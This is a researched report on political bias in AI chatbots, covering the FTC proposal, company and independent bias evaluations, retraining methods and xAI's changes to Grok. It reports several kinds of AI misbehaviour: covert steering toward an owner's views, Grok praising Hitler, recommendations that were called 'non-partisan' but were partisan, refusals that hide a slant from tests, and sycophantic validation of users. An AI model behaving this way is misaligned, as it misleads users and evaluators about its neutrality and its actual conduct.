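The supporters' better argument is that the FTC's theory doesn't require chatbots to express particular views. Even Moriarty, who criticises the proposal, points out that it concerns claims about AI models, not their output. A company could sell an openly progressive chatbot, just as a newspaper can have an openly progressive editorial page. On this reading, the FTC would only stop companies from selling a slanted product as a neutral one.

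Critics reply that the government would still become the judge of truth. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, argue that developers have no neutral version of a model to return to, because post-training always involves choosing which answers to reward. They compare the policy to a hypothetical agency rule requiring newspapers to drop an undisclosed ideological aim or carry a permanent disclaimer, and think the US constitution's protection of free speech rules out both policies.

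They also object that the proposal is one-sided, since the FTC names "equity" as an improper aim and gives no conservative example. A later administration could use the same power against a chatbot's answers about climate change or vaccines. But the groups accept that the government may generally choose which models to buy for itself, so the July 2025 order might be lawful even if the FTC's proposal is not.

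In its comment, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) makes a different argument about Colorado, distinguishing a chatbot's speech from decisions about who gets a job or a flat. Discrimination in those decisions is conduct, which states have long regulated. The ACLU adds that consumers may well expect an AI tool to obey anti-discrimination laws, and that the FTC offers no evidence that they don't. If they do, a tool that obeys those laws can't deceive them by doing so.

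This seems right for hiring and housing, where the FTC's idea of a suppressed "correct result" is often doubtful. The ACLU mentions a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted male candidates because they looked for work more aggressively, which is not the same as being better qualified. Adjusting for this could make the ranking more accurate.

The evidence in a case would determine how far the FTC had to judge the truth. If it found a hidden instruction for a chatbot to favour one party, it could prove undisclosed steering without deciding which party was right. If it had only the chatbot's answers, it would need to say how an unsteered model would have answered. It could do that for factual questions, but not for questions such as whether people should have to show ID to vote. A policy limited to instructions and written training goals would avoid most of the critics' objection, but it would miss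 any slant that developers never wrote down.

Moriarty sees another legal weakness in the proposal, which treats selling a chatbot as an implied promise that it has no ideological aims. The FTC once refused to treat a company's mere silence about a product as deceptive, because the concept of deception would then have had virtually no limits. The proposal's reasoning could also apply to a chatbot that recommends products for its maker's paying partners, which the administration may not have intended.

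### Working the referees

Critics also suspect that the complaints are meant to make companies nervous. In 1992 Rich Bond, then chairman of the Republican Party, told the Washington Post why conservatives complained so much about the liberal media, comparing them to coaches who "work the refs" in the hope of a more favourable call next time. Such complaints can work even if the last call was correct.

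Conservatives later put similar pressure on social media companies. In 2016 former Facebook workers alleged that the site had kept right-leaning stories off its list of trending topics. Nine days later Mark Zuckerberg met about a dozen prominent conservatives to reassure them, according to The New Republic's *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*. Facebook then had a former Republican senator, Jon Kyl, interview more than a hundred conservatives. By the time he reported in 2019, the company had loosened one of the advertising rules they disliked and had staff whose job was to work with right-leaning groups.

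In May 2020, days after Twitter fact-checked his claims about postal voting, Trump signed an order suggesting that the FTC could treat a platform's moderation as deceptive if it contradicted the company's promises. The 2026 proposal applies much the same idea to chatbots. In a 2021 report, New York University's Stern Center found no reliable evidence that the platforms were biased against conservatives and called the accusation "itself a form of disinformation". Meta still ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025, and Zuckerberg repeated some of the complaints.

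Both New Republic articles are by a critic who used to work at Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. They show that concessions followed complaints, but not that the complaints caused them. Zuckerberg may have had other reasons to drop fact-checking, such as its cost or a change of mind.

One of the episodes also fits the supporters' account and shows that a complaint meant to pressure a company can still lead to the repair of a real fault. In 2018 Trump accused Twitter of hiding prominent Republicans. Twitter did have a fault that kept about 600,000 accounts out of its search suggestions, which it fixed within days. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, later conceded that the effect on the two parties "was not impartial".

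The accusation against chatbots has better support than the one against social media, because people with no stake in the dispute have found a left lean. This makes it harder to tell an honest complaint from a tactical one. Perhaps the best sign of an honest complaint is that the person making it welcomes a matched test and stops complaining about a model that passes it, since someone who wants favourable treatment rather than a correction has no reason to stop.

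The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute cited in The New Republic, argued in 2025 that the vague standard in the purchasing order works as a standing threat, because companies would rather overcomply than risk violating it. Even an unfinished FTC proposal can have this effect. A developer with hundreds of millions of dollars in government contracts might tilt its model slightly to the right as a precaution, and outsiders would see the new answers but not the reason for them.

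### Slants that favour conservatives

The complaints have not followed the size of each chatbot's slant. Grok leaned left in the Washington Post's test, and AEI found that it too preferred left-of-centre think tanks. Yet the MRC's Dan Schneider praised Grok for letting users see its sources and for crediting the Fox News report on Platner. Gemini presented both sides much more often than the other models in the Post's test, but it was one of the three chatbots that Fox News criticised.

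Vance made a similar exception in a speech on 1 December 2026, saying that the creators of nearly every powerful model were extremely progressive, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", and would build their worldview into every answer. He wants Congress to protect free speech in the age of AI and warned that, without such protection, the next Democratic president would preside over unprecedented censorship, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*. So conservatives seem to judge a chatbot partly by its owner's politics.

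The FTC's proposal also leaves out the documented cases of xAI changing Grok in line with Musk's views, although these are closer to undisclosed steering than anything in the MRC's complaints. It mentions xAI only once, in a footnote on how companies advertise accuracy, which quotes the description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". In September 2025, two months after the order against "woke AI", the federal government's purchasing agency made Grok available to every agency for 42 cents each.

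In September 2026 the White House appeared to have gone further by altering its own chatbot so that it no longer contradicted some of Trump's claims, according to *Trump's AI Chatbot No Longer Refuting All His Wild Claims* (Leeman, 2026). If so, the administration was steering its own product while wanting private companies to disclose how they steer theirs. Anyone who had saved the chatbot's earlier answers could repeat the questions and measure the change.

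The evidence is that conservatives complain about slants that hurt them and ignore or defend those that help. This doesn't mean they systematically search for slants they can use, and no internal document or leak comparable to the Visigent presentation shows the MRC, or any other group in this campaign, looking for questions on which chatbots favour the right. Liberal journalists have an interest in finding the slants that help conservatives, and they were among those who publicised the changes to Grok. Milgrom and Roberts's theory predicts roughly this when two sides have opposed interests, though someone else still needs to check each side's evidence.

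Conservatives may gain more from the sources chatbots use than from the models themselves. Four months after the MRC complained about media contracts, Meta signed AI content deals with publishers including Fox News, the Daily Caller, the Washington Examiner, CNN and Le Monde. It added the conservative channel Newsmax in July 2026. On 30 November, Apple listed Newsmax among many news organisations whose reporting will inform its Siri AI assistant. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had warned Apple in February that favouring news articles for their politics might be illegal.

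Apple has not explained why it chose Newsmax, and may simply have wanted a wider range of sources. Newsmax's accuracy made it a questionable choice, since it had paid $67 million and $40 million to settle defamation suits by two voting machine companies. Including it could correct a slant or create one, depending on how Siri AI uses it. Answers could become more even-handed if Siri AI cites Newsmax to report what conservatives think about a bill, but less accurate if it relies on Newsmax for facts about an election. Apple could test this by asking Siri AI the same political questions with and without Newsmax in the list.

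## What AI companies changed after being accused of bias

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all published figures in 2025 suggesting that their models treated politics fairly, or more fairly than before. A company's own figures aren't enough to establish that it corrected a bias, but outsiders have since tested many of these companies' models, including versions from before and after the announcements.

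### Meta's figures for Llama 4

Meta conceded the conservatives' main point in April 2025, when it released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. According to 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*, Meta wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics". It wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue.

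Meta offered three measurements instead of a definition of bias. Llama 4 refused to respond to debated topics 2% of the time, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, interest.co.nz reports. Fewer than 1% of responses showed unequal refusals, in which a model answers one side's question but not the other's. Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok. Meta did not publish its questions or its grading method, so nobody else can repeat the test. Grok was also a doubtful basis for comparison, since later tests found that it leaned left too.

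Seven months later, Anthropic included a Llama 4 model in its own evaluation and measured a refusal rate of 9%, the highest of the six models it tested. The two figures could both be right, because Anthropic's prompts included requests for persuasive essays and jokes, which a model may refuse more often than questions. Whether fewer refusals are an improvement is also disputed. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios that refusals help make a model usable for many people, and that he didn't know why Meta would advertise having fewer (*Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025).

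### OpenAI's score and Anthropic's pairs

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* described a much more detailed test. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. The reasoning version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving the model's own political opinions, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

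On this scale the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of bias. The share among political answers would be higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

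Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never says what it means by bias. Two of the five faults its test measures concern how ChatGPT treats the user's politics, so a chatbot that flatters liberals and conservatives equally would score badly without leaning either way. The score also has no direction, so a model that moved from a mild left lean to an equally mild right lean could get the same result twice. OpenAI did find that angry liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

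Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* followed in November 2025 and defined bias as unequal treatment of opposed requests. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as a request to defend the Democrats' health policy paired with one to defend the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a pair as even-handed if the model being tested helped with both requests and gave similar depth and evidence.

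In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic gave the Claude models a system prompt telling them to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, which may have helped Claude. Using a Claude model as the grader seems to have mattered less. GPT-5 agreed with that grader on 92% of a sample of pairs of responses, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

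The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of replies when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether a polite evasion counts as unequal treatment. It should, because a user who asks for an argument and gets only pleasantries has received less help than the user on the other side.

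Anthropic published the prompts and the grader's instructions, so this is the easiest of the three evaluations to check. It later reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, according to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* (2026).

### What users and the Washington Post saw

Three political scientists, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the slant of the anonymous answers, two at a time. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans both saw nearly all the models as leaning towards the Democrats. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left lean in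 nearly every model's answers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

An accurate answer can look partisan to someone who dislikes the facts, so a perceived slant may not be real. But a perceived left lean is harder to dismiss when Democrats see it too.

In June 2026, the Washington Post put these questions to six models for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), limiting each answer to 30 words. It sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The share was 70% for DeepSeek, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in the other 93%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The test had 30 questions,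 so Claude and Grok differed by only one answer.

OpenAI and Google told the Post that they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that people don't use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more room for context.

The replication *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* suggests that the companies had a point. It first repeated the Post's method and got similar results. Without the 30-word limit, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 62%. Without any of the Post's instructions, which also told the models to write for 14-year-olds and not to give "the essay" a title, the share fell to 34%. The replication then dropped questions on which few Republicans hold the supposedly right-wing view, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. On the remaining 19 questions, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 16% of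 the time and Claude never did.

The author wanted to show that the Post had exaggerated, and worried that its report would help Donald Trump put pressure on AI companies. But in the author's own results, when two newer models graded the answers more strictly, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30% of Claude's, even on the 19 mainstream questions and without any instructions. GPT-5.5 usually mentioned the conservative case and then sided against it. The Post seems to have been roughly right that ChatGPT leans left, but wrong about how often it leaves out one side.

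### Slant that shows only across many answers

A model can also favor one side without doing so openly. Phan and colleagues call this covert political bias and list 38 techniques that produce it. A chatbot might write that one party's economist "stated" something and the other's "claimed" it. It might add a caveat to every statistic that helps conservatives and none to those that help liberals, or end its summary of one side's speech with the speech's success and its summary of the other side's with the speaker's errors. Each choice is defensible in isolation, and a reader who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with.

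Phan and colleagues tested for this pattern with 50 pairs of opposed subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked each model to argue separately that each subject was good, bad, right and wrong, in five wordings, which made 1,000 pairs of answers. An AI judge compared the tone of the two answers in each pair, and a second judge rated how helpful each answer was.

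None of the leading models did well on tone. The best, an earlier version of Grok, scored 47%, and most scored between 30% and 41%. The choice of judge changed the scores somewhat but had little effect on which models scored highest.

The choice of subjects is more of a problem, because the members of a pair, such as Islam and Christianity, empathy and logic, or MSNBC and Fox News, differ in more than their politics. Fox News paid a very large settlement over false claims about the 2020 election, so an honest critic may have more to write about it than about MSNBC. Some of the unevenness that the judge counted as bias could therefore reflect real differences between the subjects. This concern applies more to a list of misdeeds than to a caveat or a choice of verb.

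### Passing one test and failing another

Because several of these tests covered GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it's possible to see how much a verdict depends on the test.

| Test | Measure | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul's 30-word answers | Only left-leaning arguments (lower is better) | 80% | 7% | 43% (version 4.8) |
| The replication, mainstream questions, no instructions | Only left-leaning arguments (lower is better) | 16% | Not tested | 0% (version 4.8) |
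| Anthropic's paired requests, run by Phan and colleagues | Equal help for both sides (higher is better) | 90% | 91% | 90% (version 4.7) |
| Tone on opposed subjects | Equal tone (higher is better) | 38% | 41% | 39% (version 4.7) |
| Forced choice between policies | Negative is Democratic, positive is Republican | −8.0 | Almost always refused | −5.0 (version 4.7) |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini are 73 points apart in the Post's test and one point apart on Anthropic's paired requests. The Post's test measures which side a model takes when the user hasn't chosen one, while Anthropic's measures whether it argues equally well for whichever side the user chooses. When the Post asked GPT-5.5 for a short answer on whether to keep the death penalty, it argued for abolition. But if one user asked for the best case for the death penalty and another asked for the best case against it, GPT-5.5 might write two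 equally good essays, which would earn full marks on Anthropic's test.

The last row comes from a test in which Phan and colleagues repeatedly made each model choose which of two policies it would rather the government adopt. They placed the results on a scale built from simulated answers by American politicians, with Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. GPT-5.5 therefore picked policies much as a mainstream Democrat would. Hardly any users make a chatbot choose this way, but the preference may still influence which arguments it puts first in a longer answer.

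Each company chose a test that reflects what it wants its product to do, and its models did reasonably well on it. This isn't necessarily cynical, since developers train towards the goals they measure. But a company can truthfully report that its model passed while users still encounter a slant the test doesn't cover. OpenAI's evaluation, for example, left out web search, so a slant in the sources its models find online could grow without changing the score.

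### Four ways to respond to a complaint

A company that accepts a complaint of bias can have its chatbot present both sides, make it refuse, change its sources or retrain it.

*Presenting both sides.* Gemini presents both sides most consistently, and the Post's results show that this works for short answers. A company can partly achieve this by instructing its model to be neutral. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, people, especially Republicans, perceived noticeably less left lean when models were told to be neutral, and users were more satisfied. But in Phan and colleagues' trial of Anthropic's published instructions, many fully helpful answers became only partly helpful.

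Presenting both sides is also sometimes inappropriate. Only Gemini gave the Post an argument for conquering other countries' territory, which was that it could strengthen the American economy. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is only one value that matters, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

Training a model to refuse political questions is the easiest response, and it can hide a slant from a test without removing it. Suppose a chatbot has to choose between a Democratic and a Republican policy 100 times and picks the Democratic one 90 times. After complaints, its developer trains it to refuse most such questions. It now refuses 80 times, picks the Democratic policy 18 times and picks the Republican one twice. A tester who counts each refusal as half a vote for each side gets 18 + 40 =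 58 for the Democrats, which looks close to balanced. But the chatbot still favours the Democratic policy in nine of every ten answers it gives. If a user asks it to summarise the two policies, the summary can show the same preference.

Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes declined to choose, and Phan and colleagues counted those refusals in this way, so its position of −5.0 may understate its lean. They left Gemini out of the forced-choice results because it refused so often. Gemini still scored only 41% for equal tone.

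Refusals and evasions can themselves create a slant if a model applies them unevenly. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, had seen governments put similar pressure on social media companies. A chatbot that is more reluctant to criticise governments that punish criticism helps those governments, whatever the reason for its reluctance.

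Before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI added voting information to ChatGPT from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local election officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). OpenAI also arranged to get American and Brazilian election results from the Associated Press, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). Both arrangements deal with questions that have a right answer, such as the deadline for registering, and don't address a trained slant on taxes or abortion.

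The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). About 36% contained a factual error. The 90% combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how many answers were slanted.

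*Changing the training* takes the most work and is the only one of the four changes that acts directly on a trained slant. Anthropic has done this since early 2024 by rewarding Claude for answers that fit written descriptions of its character. One description says that Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

Phan and colleagues developed Political Consistency Training, a method aimed specifically at covert bias. They started from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and kept about 500 with clear left and right sides. Half of the training prompts asked the model to describe an issue. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already written two answers, one with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin. A judge placed the trained model's answer between these two on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) and rated its helpfulness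 from 0 to 2.

The reward is the product of two scores, one for balance and one for helpfulness. A balanced answer scores 4 for balance, a slightly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. A helpful answer scores 3 for helpfulness, an evasive one 1 and a useless one 0. A balanced and helpful answer therefore gets 12, a slightly slanted but helpful one 6, and a balanced but evasive one 4. This keeps the model from doing well by hedging, which a reward for balance alone would have taught it to do.

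The other half of the prompts asked how good or bad a particular left-wing or right-wing position was. On these prompts, the model scored higher for direct, thoughtful help and lower for refusing or hedging, whichever side the question favoured.

The retrained model, Qwen3-14B, improved greatly on both tone and helpfulness. It also improved on tests it had not been trained for. On Anthropic's paired requests it rose from 82% to 98%, ahead of every leading model that Phan and colleagues tested. Its score on choices between policies moved from −8.1 to −5.0, although the training did not reward it for choosing different policies. The retraining took only about 1,000 prompts, so cost is unlikely to stop larger companies from trying it.

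The method's weak point is how it defines the midpoint. If the "right-wing" answers that Gemini wrote were milder than the "left-wing" ones, the retrained model would have learned to treat a slightly left-leaning answer as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked and found that the two answers in Gemini's pairs were mostly distinct, but when GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs, the answers in more than half of them were hard to tell apart. The scores also don't measure accuracy. A developer could use the same procedure to train a right-leaning model by moving the reward's peak from 3 to 4. Phan and colleagues cite David Rozado, who showed that light retraining can move a model to almost any position on the political spectrum.

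### Whether some left lean is unavoidable

Hagendorff would consider much of this effort a mistake. He argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest will necessarily lean left. He cites an experiment by Fulay and colleagues in which training for truthfulness alone made a model lean further left, and studies linking left-wing governments to lower inequality and longer lives. He thinks "bias" is the wrong word because a neutral model would have to be indifferent to harm.

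His point about honesty is hard to dispute for questions of fact. But many of the questions in these tests have no factual answer, and a commitment to being harmless doesn't settle them either. Both sides of the abortion debate believe they are preventing harm, and they disagree about whom to count. Someone who wants voters to show photo ID may be worried about fraud, which is also a harm. A model needs further assumptions about which harms matter most before "avoid harm" leads to a left-wing answer on such questions, and developers don't have to train those assumptions in. The studies of governments don't supply them, since a correlation between left-wing government and life expectancy doesn't determine how a chatbot should describe Ronald Reagan.

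The differences between models also count against Hagendorff's argument. Google and OpenAI both try to make their models harmless and honest, yet Gemini gave one-sided left-wing answers to 7% of the Post's questions, while GPT-5.5 did so for 80%. If those aims alone produced the lean, the results should have been closer. The retrained Qwen model became both more even-handed and more helpful. This doesn't fully refute Hagendorff, because Phan and colleagues did not test whether the model remained as harmless and honest, and it still chose Democratic policies more often than not.

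Hagendorff could answer that some uneven treatment is right, because a blanket attack on Islam may do more damage than one on Christianity in a country where Muslims are a small minority. This position is reasonable, but it is a contested political judgment, and a company that adopts it should tell users so.

The replication proposes a different link between harmlessness and the left lean. Companies train hard against bigotry, because a chatbot that praises Hitler does them far more damage than one that is too progressive. In the text models learn from, the bigotry easiest to recognise comes mostly from the far right, often alongside praise for Trump and links to ordinary conservative websites. A model that learns to avoid the bigotry may also become wary of the conservative material that appears with it. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it's correct, part of the lean is an unintended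 result of training for harmlessness. A developer could reduce it by showing the model more examples of ordinary conservative opinion that it should treat normally.

### What political pressure achieved

The timing of the announcements suggests that politics influenced them. Meta's came three months after Trump's first order on ideological bias in AI, and OpenAI's came three months after the order on federal purchasing. Anthropic published its evaluation as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025), a week before the deadline for guidance on which models agencies could buy (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

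However, some of the work was older. Anthropic began training for even-handedness about a year before Trump returned to office, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in 2023 to make the default version of ChatGPT as neutral as possible. Companies also had commercial reasons. Hall told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party, so a slanted chatbot risks annoying customers on both sides. Because federal contracts are commercial too, political and commercial motives are difficult to separate.

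The effect on the models is easier to examine, because Phan and colleagues also tested older versions. Their results support OpenAI's claim of progress up to October 2025. GPT-4o scored 28% for equal tone and 52% for helpfulness, and GPT-5 scored 43% and 87%. That is a correction by the standard used here, but it did not last. GPT-5.1 fell to 32% and 72%, and GPT-5.2 scored only 51% for helpfulness. GPT-5.5 improved somewhat but still scored lower than GPT-5 on both measures. OpenAI had published its method and was still under political pressure throughout this period.

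Claude made a smaller but more lasting gain. Its score for equal tone rose from 30% to 39%, and its helpfulness score from 59% to 64%, between Opus 4.1, which Anthropic tested for its November 2025 announcement, and Opus 4.7. Anthropic's own test showed no improvement, with both versions scoring 95%. Google's Gemini got slightly worse overall between versions 2.5 and 3.1.

Political pressure probably affected what the companies published more than how their models answered. It gave them a reason to define bias, measure it and release the results. Anyone who wants to check a later complaint of bias can use the prompts Anthropic published.

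A model's political lean can persist even when the company behind it has listened to critics. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises a model called Arya as built on conservative principles, but half of Arya's answers to the Post still contained only left-leaning arguments. Gab had both political and commercial reasons to remove the lean and had not managed to do so.

American conservatives have put much less pressure on companies outside the United States, so those companies' models offer a rough comparison. France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek averaged 57% and 56% across Phan and colleagues' two measures. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 57%, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 52%. If American political pressure had done much to correct covert bias, the American models should have done better than the foreign ones. The comparison is weak because Mistral and DeepSeek also want American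 customers, and because nobody knows how the American models would have scored without the complaints.

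## Grok from 2025 to 2026: complaints and adjustments

Conservatives who complained about Grok had an advantage over those who complained about ChatGPT, because Grok's owner, Elon Musk, largely agreed with them. Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, gave at least $458 million to Republican causes in the 2026 election cycle and posted "Vote red today!" on the day of the midterms, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Deletes Posts Urging Republican Votes After Democrats Win US Midterms*. If complaints from the right can change a chatbot's slant, they should have changed Grok's.

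### Musk's promises and the July 2025 instructions

Two weeks after Grok's launch in 2023, conservatives were already objecting to its answers on diversity programmes and transgender rights. According to The New Republic, Musk replied that the internet, which supplied Grok's training data, was "overrun with woke nonsense" and that Grok would get better.

When asked about political violence in June 2025, Grok answered that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier, which several studies support. Serrano's *'Major Fail'* reports that Musk called the answer a "major fail" and promised to fix it. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's system prompt. The new version told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, PolitiFact reports. After the change, Grok linked the left to more violent incidents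 since 2016.

The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because the first was about how deadly the violence was and the second was about the number of incidents, including riots. An accurate answer would mention both, so replacing one with the other was not a correction.

Another of Musk's fixes concerned a question with no factual answer. When a user asked in July what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for "this idiotic response" and wrote that he would fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates. This answer was closer to what Musk wanted, but no more accurate or even-handed.

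The July instructions also had effects that xAI didn't want. One user reported that Grok had said electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline for a time and apologised. According to The Decoder, the company blamed outdated instructions that had led Grok to copy the tone of extremist posts on X.

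To measure the effect of the changes, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. It used the API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model, and repeated the questions with the different system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage FlowingData (2025) quotes.

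This is unusually good evidence because the reporters kept the questions the same and changed the instructions. They also tested a business version without xAI's editorial instructions, which gave much more neutral answers, similar to ChatGPT's and Gemini's. The instructions may therefore have produced a reversal on economic questions, but this is uncertain because other tests find that ChatGPT itself leans left.

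Grok 4, which xAI released that month, acquired a different slant without any known instruction. When a user asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it looked at polls and then searched for Musk's posts on X. It noted that his latest posts didn't mention the race, according to AFP. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for those of Musk or the company. The company then added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded.

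xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which should make such changes easy to follow. But Willison found that one of the sentences xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts had never appeared in the published versions. Someone who relied on those versions would have missed it.

### Ballots filled in for Democrats

On 4 November 2025, when several states and cities held elections, an X account called Insider Wire posted a screenshot in which Grok, given a sample Virginia ballot, recommended Democrats for every office. Chaya Raichik, who runs the conservative account Libs of TikTok, publicly asked Musk why Grok was telling everyone to vote for Democrats.

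The MRC repeated the experiment with sample ballots from Virginia, New Jersey and New York City, each time asking, "Hey Grok, who should I vote for?", and requesting names and parties. MRC Free Speech America (2025) reports that Grok chose Democrats for Virginia's three statewide offices and some local ones. Its answer for Virginia included the explanation that these choices favoured "progressive policies on education, affordability, and equity", but omitted the leaked messages in which Jay Jones, the Democratic candidate for attorney general, had fantasised about an elected official getting shot. For New York, Grok chose Zohran Mamdani and five other Democratic nominees, and called this a "non-partisan recommendation".

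A writer for the conservative site PJ Media tried the same thing and got a different result. Grok didn't recommend a candidate in Virginia or New York, but it did advise a "yes" vote on California's Proposition 50, a redistricting plan backed by the state's Democratic governor.

All three of the MRC's ballots came from places where Democrats usually do well, so a chatbot that simply picked front-runners would have chosen many of the same people. Grok's remark about progressive policies suggests that it wasn't only picking front-runners, at least in Virginia, but the MRC could have checked by uploading a ballot from a strongly Republican county.

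The MRC's test was weak, but Grok may well have leaned left that autumn. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025, although the lab that published the ratings ranked OpenAI's models as the most left-wing. The MRC's complaint therefore had some independent support.

The MRC blamed Grok's sources, which included the Associated Press, CNN and the Washington Post. Wikipedia appeared at least six times among the sources for Virginia. Musk had long accused Wikipedia of bias, and eight days earlier xAI had launched a rival, Grokipedia, with more than 885,000 articles. Many of them cited Wikipedia, according to Paoli (2025), so a chatbot that switched to Grokipedia would still depend partly on Wikipedia.

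### What Musk and xAI did next

Musk had publicly answered several of the summer's complaints, but neither he nor xAI is known to have replied to the ballot screenshots. On election day he called New York's ballot form a scam. PolitiFact reports that one of his objections was that it listed Andrew Cuomo, the candidate he supported, in the bottom right corner. Grok had recommended Cuomo's opponent, so its choices evidently didn't follow its owner's.

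Thirteen days later, xAI released Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes safety testing much like that for Grok 4. The model changed soon after people posted the screenshots, but xAI must have done most of the work before then.

By March 2026, xAI was marketing Grok on its politics. A spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence", according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Musk posted screenshots in which ChatGPT and Claude answered yes when asked whether America is on stolen land, while Grok answered no. In another user's comparison, Grok answered that Trump had been right to strike Iran, and ChatGPT answered that he hadn't. These examples may have been hand-picked. The Washington Post's test in June still found that Grok leaned left.

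xAI also published a measurement of its own. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a bias rate of 20.4% on a test that compares answers to opposing framings of the same question. The test counts answers that favour one side, as well as opinions where Grok should stay neutral. The card doesn't give the direction of the bias or a figure for an earlier version, so it can't show whether Grok had become more balanced. The test is missing from the contents of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, although tests of honesty and flattery remain.

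### The Convovo study

In October 2026, the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used the API to ask two models whom to vote for in each of nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the prompt added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok 4.7 named a Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named a Democrat in 97%.

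The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races. This figure adds little to the other two, because a model that picks Republicans 92% of the time and one that picks Democrats 97% of the time can agree in at most 11% of races.

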